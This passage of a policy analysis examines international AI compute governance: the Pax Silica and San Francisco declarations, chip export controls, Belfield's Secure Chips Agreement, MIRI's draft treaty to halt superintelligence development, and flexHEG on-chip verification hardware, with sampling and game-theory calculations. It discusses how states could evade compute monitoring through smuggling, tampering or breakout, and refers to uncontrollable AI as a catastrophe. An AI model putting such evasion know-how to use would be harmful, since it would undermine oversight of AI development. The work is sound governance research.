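The two-page *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no duty to verify anything, and its signatories only "recognize", "believe" and "encourage". Its closest reference to chip controls is a sentence on the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, so each country keeps its existing rules. It doesn't mention registering chips, inspecting data centres or reporting training runs. The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding, according to a Euronews report that Tao cites.

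The benefit is just as loosely worded. Signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", covering the full range of AI technology, but the text doesn't specify who counts as trusted, how many chips they would get or what would happen if a partner broke its commitments. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) also promises new opportunities for European business without mentioning any quantity of chips.

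Ten countries went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. Half of them had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign, but the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to do so within days, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded that countries should not form closed circles in AI.

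According to the State Department's account in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the declaration gives the signatories common definitions of the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, including manufacturing equipment, ports and energy networks. It also calls for stronger enforcement of national policies and proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply-chain cooperation, secure hubs, and security and resilience. The last two could in principle discuss checks on chips, but the account describes no obligation for signatories to carry out or accept them. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that it does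 not specify how the signatories will carry out their commitments.

The most relevant project is a customs scheme called the Silicon Highway. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify shipments cryptographically, compare cargo lists with customs declarations and speed up goods from trusted shippers. Bean suggests that such tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. It might detect a crate whose paperwork changes on the way, but it would not track the chips after they left the port. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had found no public record of a winning bidder. The State Department described a commitment of up to $50 million, while the official grant listing gave total funding as zero.

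Pax Silica therefore requires little of its members and guarantees them little. Bean reports criticism that it is unfocused, centres on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. He warns that it will fail unless partners see clear benefits. In terms of the joining condition Barrett used for the ozone treaty, Pax Silica's cost of compliance is close to zero, so its growing membership does not show that countries would join a more demanding agreement.

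### Buyers, sellers and trusted firms

A verification regime gets most of its leverage from buyers' demand for chips. A company that needs 100,000 processors for a new data centre will probably accept meters and site visits if the seller insists and no one else sells processors of the same quality. The Diffusion Rule relied on this incentive, and the amounts at stake were large enough to make it plausible. The incentive works less well on a buyer that wants chips for a secret purpose, because that buyer will either lie about the purpose or try to buy from smugglers.

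Chip sellers profit even from sales to buyers who will misuse the chips. Suppose a company can sell 10,000 chips at $37,000 each, with a profit of 60 per cent, or $222 million, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the buyer will divert them. If the authorities catch a tenth of such cases and fine the seller twice the value of the sale, the expected fine is about $15 million. Even if they caught every case, it would be $148 million, still less than the profit. These numbers are invented, and they leave out prison sentences and the loss of export privileges, which executives may fear more than a fine. But they show why sales staff could be unwilling to hear an honest warning about a customer.

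Verification can put a seller at a disadvantage by giving it information it would prefer not to have. Several American export rules apply only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, how the buyer will use the goods. A company that collects location data has to act on what it finds, while a competitor that collects none can keep selling to the same customers with fewer legal duties. A regime would therefore have to require the same checks of every seller, and preferably give the data to someone who doesn't profit from the sales.

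The conflict is smaller when chips are scarce, because a seller that refuses a suspicious buyer can fill another customer's order and loses almost nothing. It is also smaller when the alternative is an outright ban, because verification lets the seller do business it would otherwise lose. This may be part of why Nvidia moved to require its tracking tool at foreign cloud companies just as Congress was preparing stricter rules.

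Firms with trusted status, by contrast, have good reason to support strict checks and to follow them, because losing the status would be expensive. A company with a universal authorisation could have built data centres across the middle countries while its rivals waited for licences, and Brookings expected it to charge higher prices as a result. Big American cloud companies would have found the status fairly easy to get, since they already had most of the required security.

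But the status is worth more when fewer companies have it, since it would give no advantage if every cloud company qualified. The firms most willing to pay for verification therefore also have a reason to lobby for entry requirements that small or foreign competitors can't meet. Such requirements would work against universal coverage, because the excluded companies would have to do without chips or find some outside the system. A regime could avoid this by charging small operators less for inspections and letting anyone who passes the same checks buy on the same terms.

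### Whether chips are a good bargaining tool

Chatham House argues that chip controls will largely fail to slow China's AI. Smugglers get around them, developers are learning to do more with less computing power, and a country may gain more from spreading AI through its economy than from owning the best model. It cites DeepSeek, which produced cheap and highly competitive models despite the controls. It also criticizes both recent administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade, and says Washington's policy changes leave allies unable to plan.

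The case for the opposite view starts with Chatham House's own concession that the controls do seem to limit Chinese companies' computing power. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after failing to train a model on Huawei's. More efficient methods also help whoever has the most chips, because a developer with ten times the hardware can use the same methods on a larger model. In bargaining, the Gulf states accepted security conditions and promised large investments to buy chips, and Singapore opened talks within two days of the November 2026 export rule.

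The two positions are closer than they look because they concern different targets. Chatham House mainly questions whether refusing chips can hold back a large country with its own developers and factories. The Gulf states and Singapore show what smaller countries will do to keep buying chips. As part of its alternative, Chatham House wants allies to jointly apply compute thresholds and checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud. Both measures would be much harder to enforce if nobody controlled the supply of chips.

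Chinese chips will do little to weaken the offer of market access until Huawei has more of them to export. Brookings thought that Brazil, India, Israel and the UAE could get more computing power in their own ways, but paying for a data centre is much easier than building a foundry.

American policy has done more damage. Suppose a Malaysian company had decided in January 2025 to spend $300 million replacing Chinese equipment, expecting authorised status to earn it an extra $200 million a year. It would have needed 18 months to recover the money, but the policy lasted only four months. A company that did nothing would have been better off, and other companies will presumably remember that the next time the United States offers chips in return for expensive changes.

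Singapore has had a similar experience with Pax Silica. It was one of the seven founding signatories and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The next day BIS made it one of the five countries covered by its new licence requirement. BIS may well be right about the risk of smuggling through Singapore, but it exempts American companies and has no equivalent exemption for Singaporean ones, even though their government signed both documents.

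## Two treaty proposals that make chips depend on membership

A treaty could turn the loose promises of Pax Silica into an explicit exchange in which only states that accepted certain checks could count on buying chips. Two detailed proposals would work this way, and both assume that some states will refuse. The Secure Chips Agreement would let frontier AI development continue under international standards, while a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns AI could cause human extinction, would halt it.

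### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2024) proposes the Secure Chips Agreement, which would depend on a second new institution, an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would set safety standards for the largest training runs and check whether each country's regulation met them. Parties to the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed the check.

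To pass, a country would have to regulate its own developers and keep track of its chips. Developers would notify their government of very large training runs (Belfield uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP). Later they might need an independent risk assessment before starting a run and outside tests before releasing the model. The agency would begin by comparing companies' published policies with the standards, then monitor chips remotely, and eventually send auditors into the largest data centres. A country that lost its certification could regain it, and its chip imports, by complying again.

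Certified countries would get large quantities of chips. They would also get help with skills and computing infrastructure, because Belfield wants the agency to spread the benefits of AI as well as police it.

O'Keefe (2024) proposed a similar bargain two months earlier in *Chips for Peace*, a title that recalls Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with poorer members, and jointly withhold chips and cloud computing from states that undercut the rules. O'Keefe would offer poorer countries more than Belfield would, including subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity and cash, and wants those countries to help write the offer.

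Belfield thinks the agreement needs only a small group at the start: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He points out that between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three. The five governments already cooperate on export controls. They would also share an interest in stopping any country from becoming a "compute haven", where developers could escape regulation much as companies escape tax.

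Most of the work would happen before any treaty. In the first phase, the exporting countries would set up a registry of advanced chips. In the second, suppliers would keep a chain of custody, so that auditors could hold the last company responsible for a chip accountable if it went missing. In the third, chipmakers would add security features to the hardware. Governments could justify these steps as better enforcement of existing export controls. They would withhold chips from states outside the International AI Agency only in the fourth phase.

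The registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. TSMC's reports would also cover AMD's chips, but none of the six would have records of the chips SMIC makes for Huawei. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency at first, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. China's absence would leave a large gap, because its factories now make enough chips in a year for 38 clusters that could each reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days.

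Some of Belfield's other assumptions also look less plausible now. In September 2024 he could cite assessments that chip smuggling was small and insignificant, but CSET's later estimate and the dies that TSMC made for Huawei make those assessments much harder to believe.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work in MIRI's Technical Governance Team, propose an agreement in which the United States and China would lead the coalition together and be the first members of its Executive Council. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that a developer in another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

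The agreement would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also ban more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training of existing models, because a developer could otherwise keep improving a powerful old model.

Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in its territory and bring it into a declared site. A large data centre could usually stay in place under private ownership once inspectors had access. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chip. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

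New chips would come under monitoring in the factory. Inspectors would follow the memory and the processor through testing, packaging and assembly until someone installed the finished chip in a declared site. Any factory that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The sales rules depend on the product as well as the buyer:

| Product | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
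| AI chips | Normally approved, with tracking | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs the consent of the whole Executive Council | Normally refused |
| Other chips made at 28 nanometres or finer, and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Needs authorisation and tracking |

The equipment rule is stricter because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips long after its owner leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues particularly worry about a country that joins, builds a supply chain with members' help and then withdraws. The council could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips at a level that allows members to replace old chips and expand approved uses, but not to stockpile.

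Because the council decides on equipment by consensus, the United States could block a sale of ASML machines to SMIC, and China could block one to TSMC. Both governments might want that power, but Taiwan has good reason to fear China having it.

The restriction in the last row of the table would affect far more of the economy than Belfield's plan. He would restrict only the most advanced AI chips, which he puts at fewer than one in 400,000 chips. The 28-nanometre threshold would cover the processors in phones and laptops, so a non-member would need the coalition's permission to import ordinary electronics components.

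### MIRI's answer to partial adoption

Critics object that a country outside the agreement could build superintelligence while the members held back. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that one reckless outsider could ruin everything, but replies that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud access could stop most outsiders from getting close to superintelligence.

Its first answer is to make joining worthwhile. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for permitted work such as medical research. Poorer countries would get technical help. The founders would also pay much of the early cost of monitoring, which might otherwise deter small states.

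States that stayed out would face trade penalties beyond the loss of chips. Members could ban imports of their AI services, partly to protect domestic companies from competitors not bound by safety rules. Members could also restrict the raw materials and other inputs that non-members would need for their own chip industries. By default, non-members could still rent monitored chips inside the coalition, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too. Allowing rentals would weaken the incentive to join, but it would also give poor countries less reason to buy smuggled chips.

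The agreement would also bar anyone in a member state from funding, teaching, publishing or hosting prohibited research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved to a non-member state to continue such work would risk arrest, and the coalition would fund jobs in safer fields so that fewer would be tempted to leave. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes these measures more feasible, but members would still have to monitor where former AI researchers worked and travelled.

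If none of this worked, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. An earlier version of the agreement, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, states that the last step could include military strikes.

### Three states that refuse

Suppose first that a small state with no AI chips stays out. Under Belfield's agreement, it can't import a large cluster, so it would have to smuggle in about 29,000 H100s to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. These would cost over $1 billion at the prices quoted earlier. Few small states could afford that or hide the result, so refusing to supply it with chips is enough by itself.

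MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is a hundred times lower. The same state would need only 290 H100s, costing about $11 million. CSET estimates that smugglers deliver that many chips to China in half a day, and such a site would be too small for satellites to pick out. The agreement would therefore rely on informants, intelligence agencies, and making refusal to join so damaging that hardly any state chose it. The threat to ordinary chip imports might be enough to deter refusal, since a small state with no AI industry gives up very little by joining. But that threat would economically coerce the whole country, which goes well beyond refusing to sell it AI hardware.

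A rich state might already have 130,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the number that Washington authorised for one Gulf company in November 2025. Belfield argues that a cut-off would still hurt such a state because chips go out of date quickly. He projects that the largest training run could reach 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030, a run that would take this state's chips more than 120 years. A government that wants to compete with the leading developers would have to come back and accept the terms.

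Yet the same chips could pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 22 days. An embargo keeps the rich state from reaching the frontier of 2030, but not from training a model that was at the frontier when Belfield wrote. His design therefore protects against the danger of falling behind, but not against the danger of what a particular model can do, for as long as the old chips work. The strongest measure he proposes is withholding more chips.

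The MIRI team recognises this problem and says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. It expects most of them to join because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both. That is plausible for the Gulf states, which have already accepted security conditions in return for chips. But a rich state that still refused could pass MIRI's limit in about five hours, long before sanctions had any effect, so the agreement would then have to rely on sabotage or force.

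The hardest refusal to handle would come from a state that hosts a supply-chain monopoly, such as the Netherlands. It would lose chip imports under either design, but that would do little harm to ASML. The coalition mainly needs the Netherlands not to sell EUV machines to outsiders. The United States could probably prevent such sales even if the Netherlands never signed, because ASML's main customers are in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, and it builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. This would mean coercing an ally, although the United States has used similar pressure before.

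Taiwan, as TSMC's host, has more bargaining power. The other hosts could threaten to cut off the company's machines and software, but doing so would eventually stop the supply of chips to everyone. Members of Belfield's proposed treaty want frontier development to continue, so carrying out this threat would be close to self-destructive. Members of MIRI's could more easily carry it out, since they would already have agreed to stop making chips wherever inspectors couldn't monitor production.

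Incentives might work better on Taiwan than threats. Scher and colleagues would let other states with particular leverage over AI join the Executive Council, but China seems unlikely to agree to a seat for Taiwan. If Taiwan joined the treaty without one, it would give Beijing a veto over TSMC's future equipment. Belfield and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving China out. Both proposals need the United States to lead, so neither has a solution if it refuses.

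### Unequal status and early exit

Belfield acknowledges that critics could fault his agreement, as they do the NPT, for dividing the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. He expects the most resentment from large chip buyers without strong AI regulation, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. He replies that the United States already decides who gets chips, and that his plan would at least give excluded countries, including China, a way to regain access.

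That is a fair answer if certification really depends on compliance. It would be less convincing if the five founders wrote the standards to suit their own companies, or if the United States kept refusing chips to a certified rival for military reasons. O'Keefe's proposal to let poorer members help design the benefits deals with part of the complaint. He also notes that many people in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear technology have fallen short.

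MIRI's limits on training would apply equally to everyone, including the two superpowers, which makes them fairer than the NPT. Authority over the system would be much less equal. The earlier draft had a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Scher and colleagues replaced it with a council led by the United States and China because a smaller group can act faster. They are probably right, but most countries would be opening their data centres to a body in which they had no vote.

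A state could also join, import as many chips as possible, and then leave. The Secure Chips Agreement would let it keep the chips it had bought. Belfield's main protection is again that chips become outdated, so a state that left would have to keep buying new ones to stay competitive.

The MIRI draft goes further by requiring 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state must send its large clusters and chip-making equipment to a place the inspectors approve, or disable them permanently. But a government that has decided to break out has little reason to hand over the chips it wants to use. If it expelled the inspectors on the first day, the rest of the notice period would be useless. The draft openly ties cooperation during the exit to avoiding attack afterwards, so the strength of its exit rule depends on the strength of that threat.

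O'Keefe suggests a less dangerous approach, designing benefits that a state can't keep if it leaves. MIRI's offer of supervised computing partly does this. If a member rents time on a cluster in another country, the coalition can end that access on the day the member withdraws. But the member then depends on foreigners for its computing, which many governments would accept only if they couldn't get their own chips.

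### When less compute is enough

Both proposals assume that dangerous AI will keep requiring large numbers of chips. Belfield says his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if developers found much more efficient algorithms or learned to train well across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

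At that rate, a state that needs 29,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in three years to train an equally capable model in the same time. The effect on MIRI's rules is more serious because their thresholds are low to begin with. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster anyone could keep without monitoring, would take two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP using fast 8-bit arithmetic. After one year of progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in eight months, and after two years of progress, in less than three months.

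The coalition could respond by lowering its limits. The draft lets officials change them immediately in an emergency, for 30 days unless the council objects. But each reduction would bring more chips and owners under inspection, and Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They think monitoring those might be impossible and would certainly be wrong, so they want to ban the research itself.

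The research ban is probably the least reliable part of the agreement, because a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics, which is harder to control than chips that are heavy, expensive and made in a few places. Inspectors would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and check that approved training runs used only methods on an approved list. Those measures could slow progress inside the coalition, where most of the experts work now. The MIRI team argues that outsiders with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

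That argument is reasonable if progress stays gradual and the outsider really has few chips. But a single discovery can bring a much larger gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The threefold rate may also be out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November 2026 that companies are using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

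Belfield's agreement is less exposed to this problem in one respect, because its members keep developing AI. They can use better algorithms themselves and may stay ahead of outsiders who have fewer chips. That could help them defend against an outsider's model, though it wouldn't stop the outsider from building one.

### The risk of conflict

The MIRI draft would let a single member attack an AI project without the council's approval if it had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence or was about to. Except in an emergency, the member should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to limit harm to civilians, publish the conditions for stopping, and stop once the danger had passed. The council would review the attack afterwards.

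These limits would make a strike easier to recognise as a limited action. Members would also promise not to treat such strikes as aggression or retaliate for them, but a non-member would not be bound by this promise and might have nuclear weapons. The draft bases the right to strike on self-defence under the UN Charter, but many lawyers doubt that self-defence covers an attack on a danger that has not yet appeared.

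The draft's broad definition makes escalation more likely. It presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. Those limits start below the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, so a company with a few hundred chips and an ordinary commercial purpose could set off a crisis. Members might use better judgement than the draft requires, but they would have incomplete intelligence and little time.

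Whether this risk is worth taking depends mostly on how dangerous superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and compare one outsider's success to a full nuclear war. On that view, stopping the project may justify a small chance of war. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in 10,000, or thinks safety research will solve the problem in time, would consider a strike on a nuclear-armed state far more dangerous than the project.

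The threat would also be much more believable against some states than others. The coalition might disable a data centre in a small country with few allies, but it would be very unlikely to bomb one in the United States or China. Either of those countries could leave the treaty with enough chips for thousands of forbidden training runs. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as precedents for dealing with holdouts, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions.

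Belfield's plan avoids military force, but it could still worsen relations with China, which may see certification as a renamed American embargo. He replies that China already faces an embargo and that the plan would give it a way out. Without military force, however, the agreement's members would have no way to stop a determined state that already had enough chips.

### How far governments have moved

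Governments are far from adopting either treaty. In September 2026 all the members of the G20, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed the American preference for existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The AI objectives adopted by the G20 (2026) are voluntary and cover matters such as training workers and sharing good practice. An international agency with its own inspectors would presumably meet more resistance than a new national regulator.

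Britain wants to go further when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors.

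None of the guardrails mentions chips, data centres or compute. The third comes closest to verification, but it concerns developers' safety practices and would not reveal an undeclared cluster. It could still be a starting point for Belfield's agency, which would need agreed standards before it could certify anyone. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

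Belfield expects countries to regulate their own developers first and harmonise the rules later. The British government, however, will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain also doesn't host any of the main bottlenecks in chip production, so it can't by itself make chips conditional on membership of the compact. The United States could, but its president opposes global regulation of AI.

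Scher and colleagues would accept a gradual start, with transparency and confidence-building measures before any ban, and the Manchester Compact might count as such a start. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). If algorithms improve threefold by then, a developer who stays within MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could train a model that would take 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today.

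## Verification hardware built into every chip

Both treaty proposals rely on sending inspectors into data centres, and a state outside the treaty could turn them away. If the means of checking were built into the chip, a buyer would import it along with the computing power, whether or not its government had signed the treaty. The most developed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, though nobody has yet built a complete one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces it in the first part of a three-part study for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

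### How a chip would check itself

A flexHEG combines an AI chip with a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is small and sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. The enclosure is a tamper-proof case around the AI chip, the guarantee processor and their memory.

Suppose a developer has to prove that it trained a model with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The guarantee processor on each chip counts the chip's operations and signs the count with a secret key. The processors then combine their counts over encrypted connections and produce a signed certificate that the total was below the limit. The developer can show this certificate to an inspector without revealing the exact total or how the model works.

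If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the key, so nobody can use the chip to sign false certificates. Manufacturers could also have the circuit blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip, which would destroy it.

The guarantee processor can check only the computation itself. A model that looks for weaknesses in a computer system does much the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the system or attack it.

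### Rules for a buyer who never signed

A flexHEG that only verifies would do little to constrain a non-member. The chip would run any workload, and an owner with something to hide could stop providing certificates. Suppliers could then refuse to sell that owner more chips, but this would hardly deter an owner who already has enough.

Manufacturers could instead configure the guarantee processor to enforce rules, for example by blocking any training run above a certain size unless the model passes a safety test. Those rules would still apply in a country that had expelled every inspector, and firmware updates could change them as algorithms improve. Each version of the firmware, the chip's low-level software, would expire after perhaps three months, and the chip would stop working until its owner installed a new version signed by an agreed group of states. This would give those states some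 control over chips they had already sold, which neither export licences nor the threat of an embargo can do.

The buyer would be letting foreign governments write the rules for its computers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest requiring every major state or bloc to sign each change to the rules, so that no country could use them against another. If the signatories couldn't agree on a new version, a majority could extend the old one, so no single government could shut down the world's chips by withholding its signature. Small clusters might always be free to run anything, though this would be hard to build into early versions.

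Smaller states could share a signature under this plan, but a state that stayed out would have no say. That gives chip importers a new reason to join, but also a reason to look for chips without the hardware, which a state with its own factories can make for itself.

### Watching the factory and keeping the register

A flaw introduced in the factory could affect thousands of devices at once, whereas someone attacking finished chips has to open them one at a time. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose close oversight of production. Staff from each major bloc would work in the factory, and its machines would need an international official's permission to make any other design. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Officials would assign finished devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur couldn't direct a compromised batch to a particular buyer.

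As a last check, inspectors would take a random sample of devices, perhaps one in 1,000, try to break into them and compare their circuits with the approved design. Each compromised device has a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping the sample. If there are 1,000 of them, the chance that all escape is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

*1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63 per cent*

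Aarne and Petrie give the same figure but mislabel the formula as the chance that inspectors sample none.

The chance of detection rises with the number of compromised devices. It is about 95 per cent for 3,000 devices, and detection is almost certain for the 29,000 needed for a 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But the chance is only 10 per cent for 100 devices, and a single compromised device may be enough to steal a finished model. These figures assume that the tests always find the flaw. If they miss it half the time, the chance of detection for 1,000 devices falls from 63 per cent to 39 per cent.

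Sampling on this scale would be a lot of work. DIGITIMES' forecast implies that the world will make about 16 million high-end AI chips in 2026, so inspectors would have to test about 16,000. Aarne and Petrie would use the most expensive imaging on only part of the sample.

An international register would also cover flexHEG devices, other AI chips, data centres, chip factories and chip-making equipment, with random inspections of each. An inspector visiting a data centre would check that the registered owner still had the device and that its enclosure was undamaged. Each device would log when it was switched off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps, because an attacker would probably turn a chip off before opening it. Owners would send broken devices to a trusted site for destruction.

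A regime could do without the register only if the enclosure were perfect, the rules blocked every violation and nobody worried about chips without the hardware. Aarne and Petrie think these conditions are very unlikely to all hold when states first start to rely on flexHEGs. So for years inspectors would have to check the built-in hardware in person, and a non-member that bought the chips could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

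### Hardware made by a rival

A guarantee processor would openly have some of the tracking and shutdown functions that China's internet regulator suspected in Nvidia's H20. Chinese buyers might fear that an American processor would copy their secrets or shut down their data centres in a crisis, while American officials might suspect that a Chinese processor would sign false certificates. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

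One answer is to publish the whole design, so that anyone can study it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Engineers could start from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for security hardware. Publication may not be enough, because an expert can hide a subtle weakness in a published design.

Engineers from rival states could instead design the hardware together and justify each choice to one another. Aarne and Petrie think this approach would suit the enclosure best. Mathematicians can prove some properties of software and circuit designs, but the physical protection an enclosure provides is harder to prove.

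If the two blocs can't work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor. The device would lock unless both processors produced the same output, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. Each bloc could also make its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest the duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. A third country could trust the result as long as it didn't think the two blocs were colluding.

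With only two processors, either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor disagree. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses using three processors that decide by majority vote. Finding a third supplier that both blocs trust might be difficult.

Joint design and duplicate parts both require the rivals to cooperate. If China stayed outside the regime, it would have no engineers on the design team and no processor in the device, so the regime could offer it only an open design. These measures are therefore better at building trust between members than at persuading a suspicious non-member to buy.

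Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, doubt that rivals can establish enough trust in any single chip. They cite a survey that found no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable attacker. They propose tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world and recording a short mathematical fingerprint of all the data passing through. An inspector could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a separate, secure facility check it. Optical splitters would let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so they would not need a processor that both trust.

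Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to build a demonstration device in a few months, which is far less time than a flexHEG would need. But someone has to guard the building to make sure it has no other cables, and the method can't find undeclared data centres. It could work well between states that have agreed to inspection, but the device isn't built into the chip, so chips sent to a state that hasn't agreed would arrive without it.

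### Would two rivals keep to the agreement?

Even with trusted hardware, a state might break the agreement if it thought it could win an AI race by moving first. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model of two rival states or blocs. If both keep to the agreement, each gets a value of 1. If one breaks it, the other follows as soon as it finds out, and they race until one side dominates or a catastrophe harms both. The model has three other quantities:

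- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for continued cooperation.
- *P(doom)* is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, such as a great-power war or AI that nobody can control.
- *P(W|D)* is the probability that the first state to break the agreement wins the race, provided that there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. A state that breaks the agreement therefore gets U(W) only if it avoids catastrophe and then wins, and cooperation holds if the expected value of this is below 1:

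*U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1*

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, cooperating is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1. Allowing for that risk, winning is worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so cooperation holds if the first mover's chance of winning is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 74 per cent. If the other side detects the violation quickly, that chance may be close to 50 per cent. Breaking the agreement would then be worth about 0.68, well below the value of cooperating.

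The result depends heavily on how much each state wants to win. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls from 74 to 56 per cent. The model also assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit in the main example would fall to about 68 per cent.

Cooperation can also be stable however large the first mover's advantage is. Aarne and Petrie print the condition for this as P(doom) > 1/U(W), but that doesn't follow from their inequality. The greatest possible advantage is a P(W|D) of 1, which leaves U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1. Dividing by U(W) gives 1 − P(doom) < 1/U(W), and so the correct condition is:

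*P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)*

When winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe has to be above one in three, not two in three as the printed version implies. The two versions give the same threshold when winning is worth 2. Above that, the printed threshold is too low. If winning is worth 4 and the risk is 0.3, the printed condition implies that the agreement is stable, but a state with a 90 per cent chance of winning could expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.52 from breaking it. The error doesn't affect the 0.74 in the main example.

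A larger limitation for the question of universality is that the model has only two players, so there is no state outside the agreement. A simple extension would add a third state, outside the agreement, with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe even while the two members cooperate. Cooperation would then be worth 0.95 to each member, and the limit in the main example would fall from 74 to 70 per cent. This effect is small, but it grows with the danger from outside, because members gain less from an agreement that doesn't protect them from that danger.

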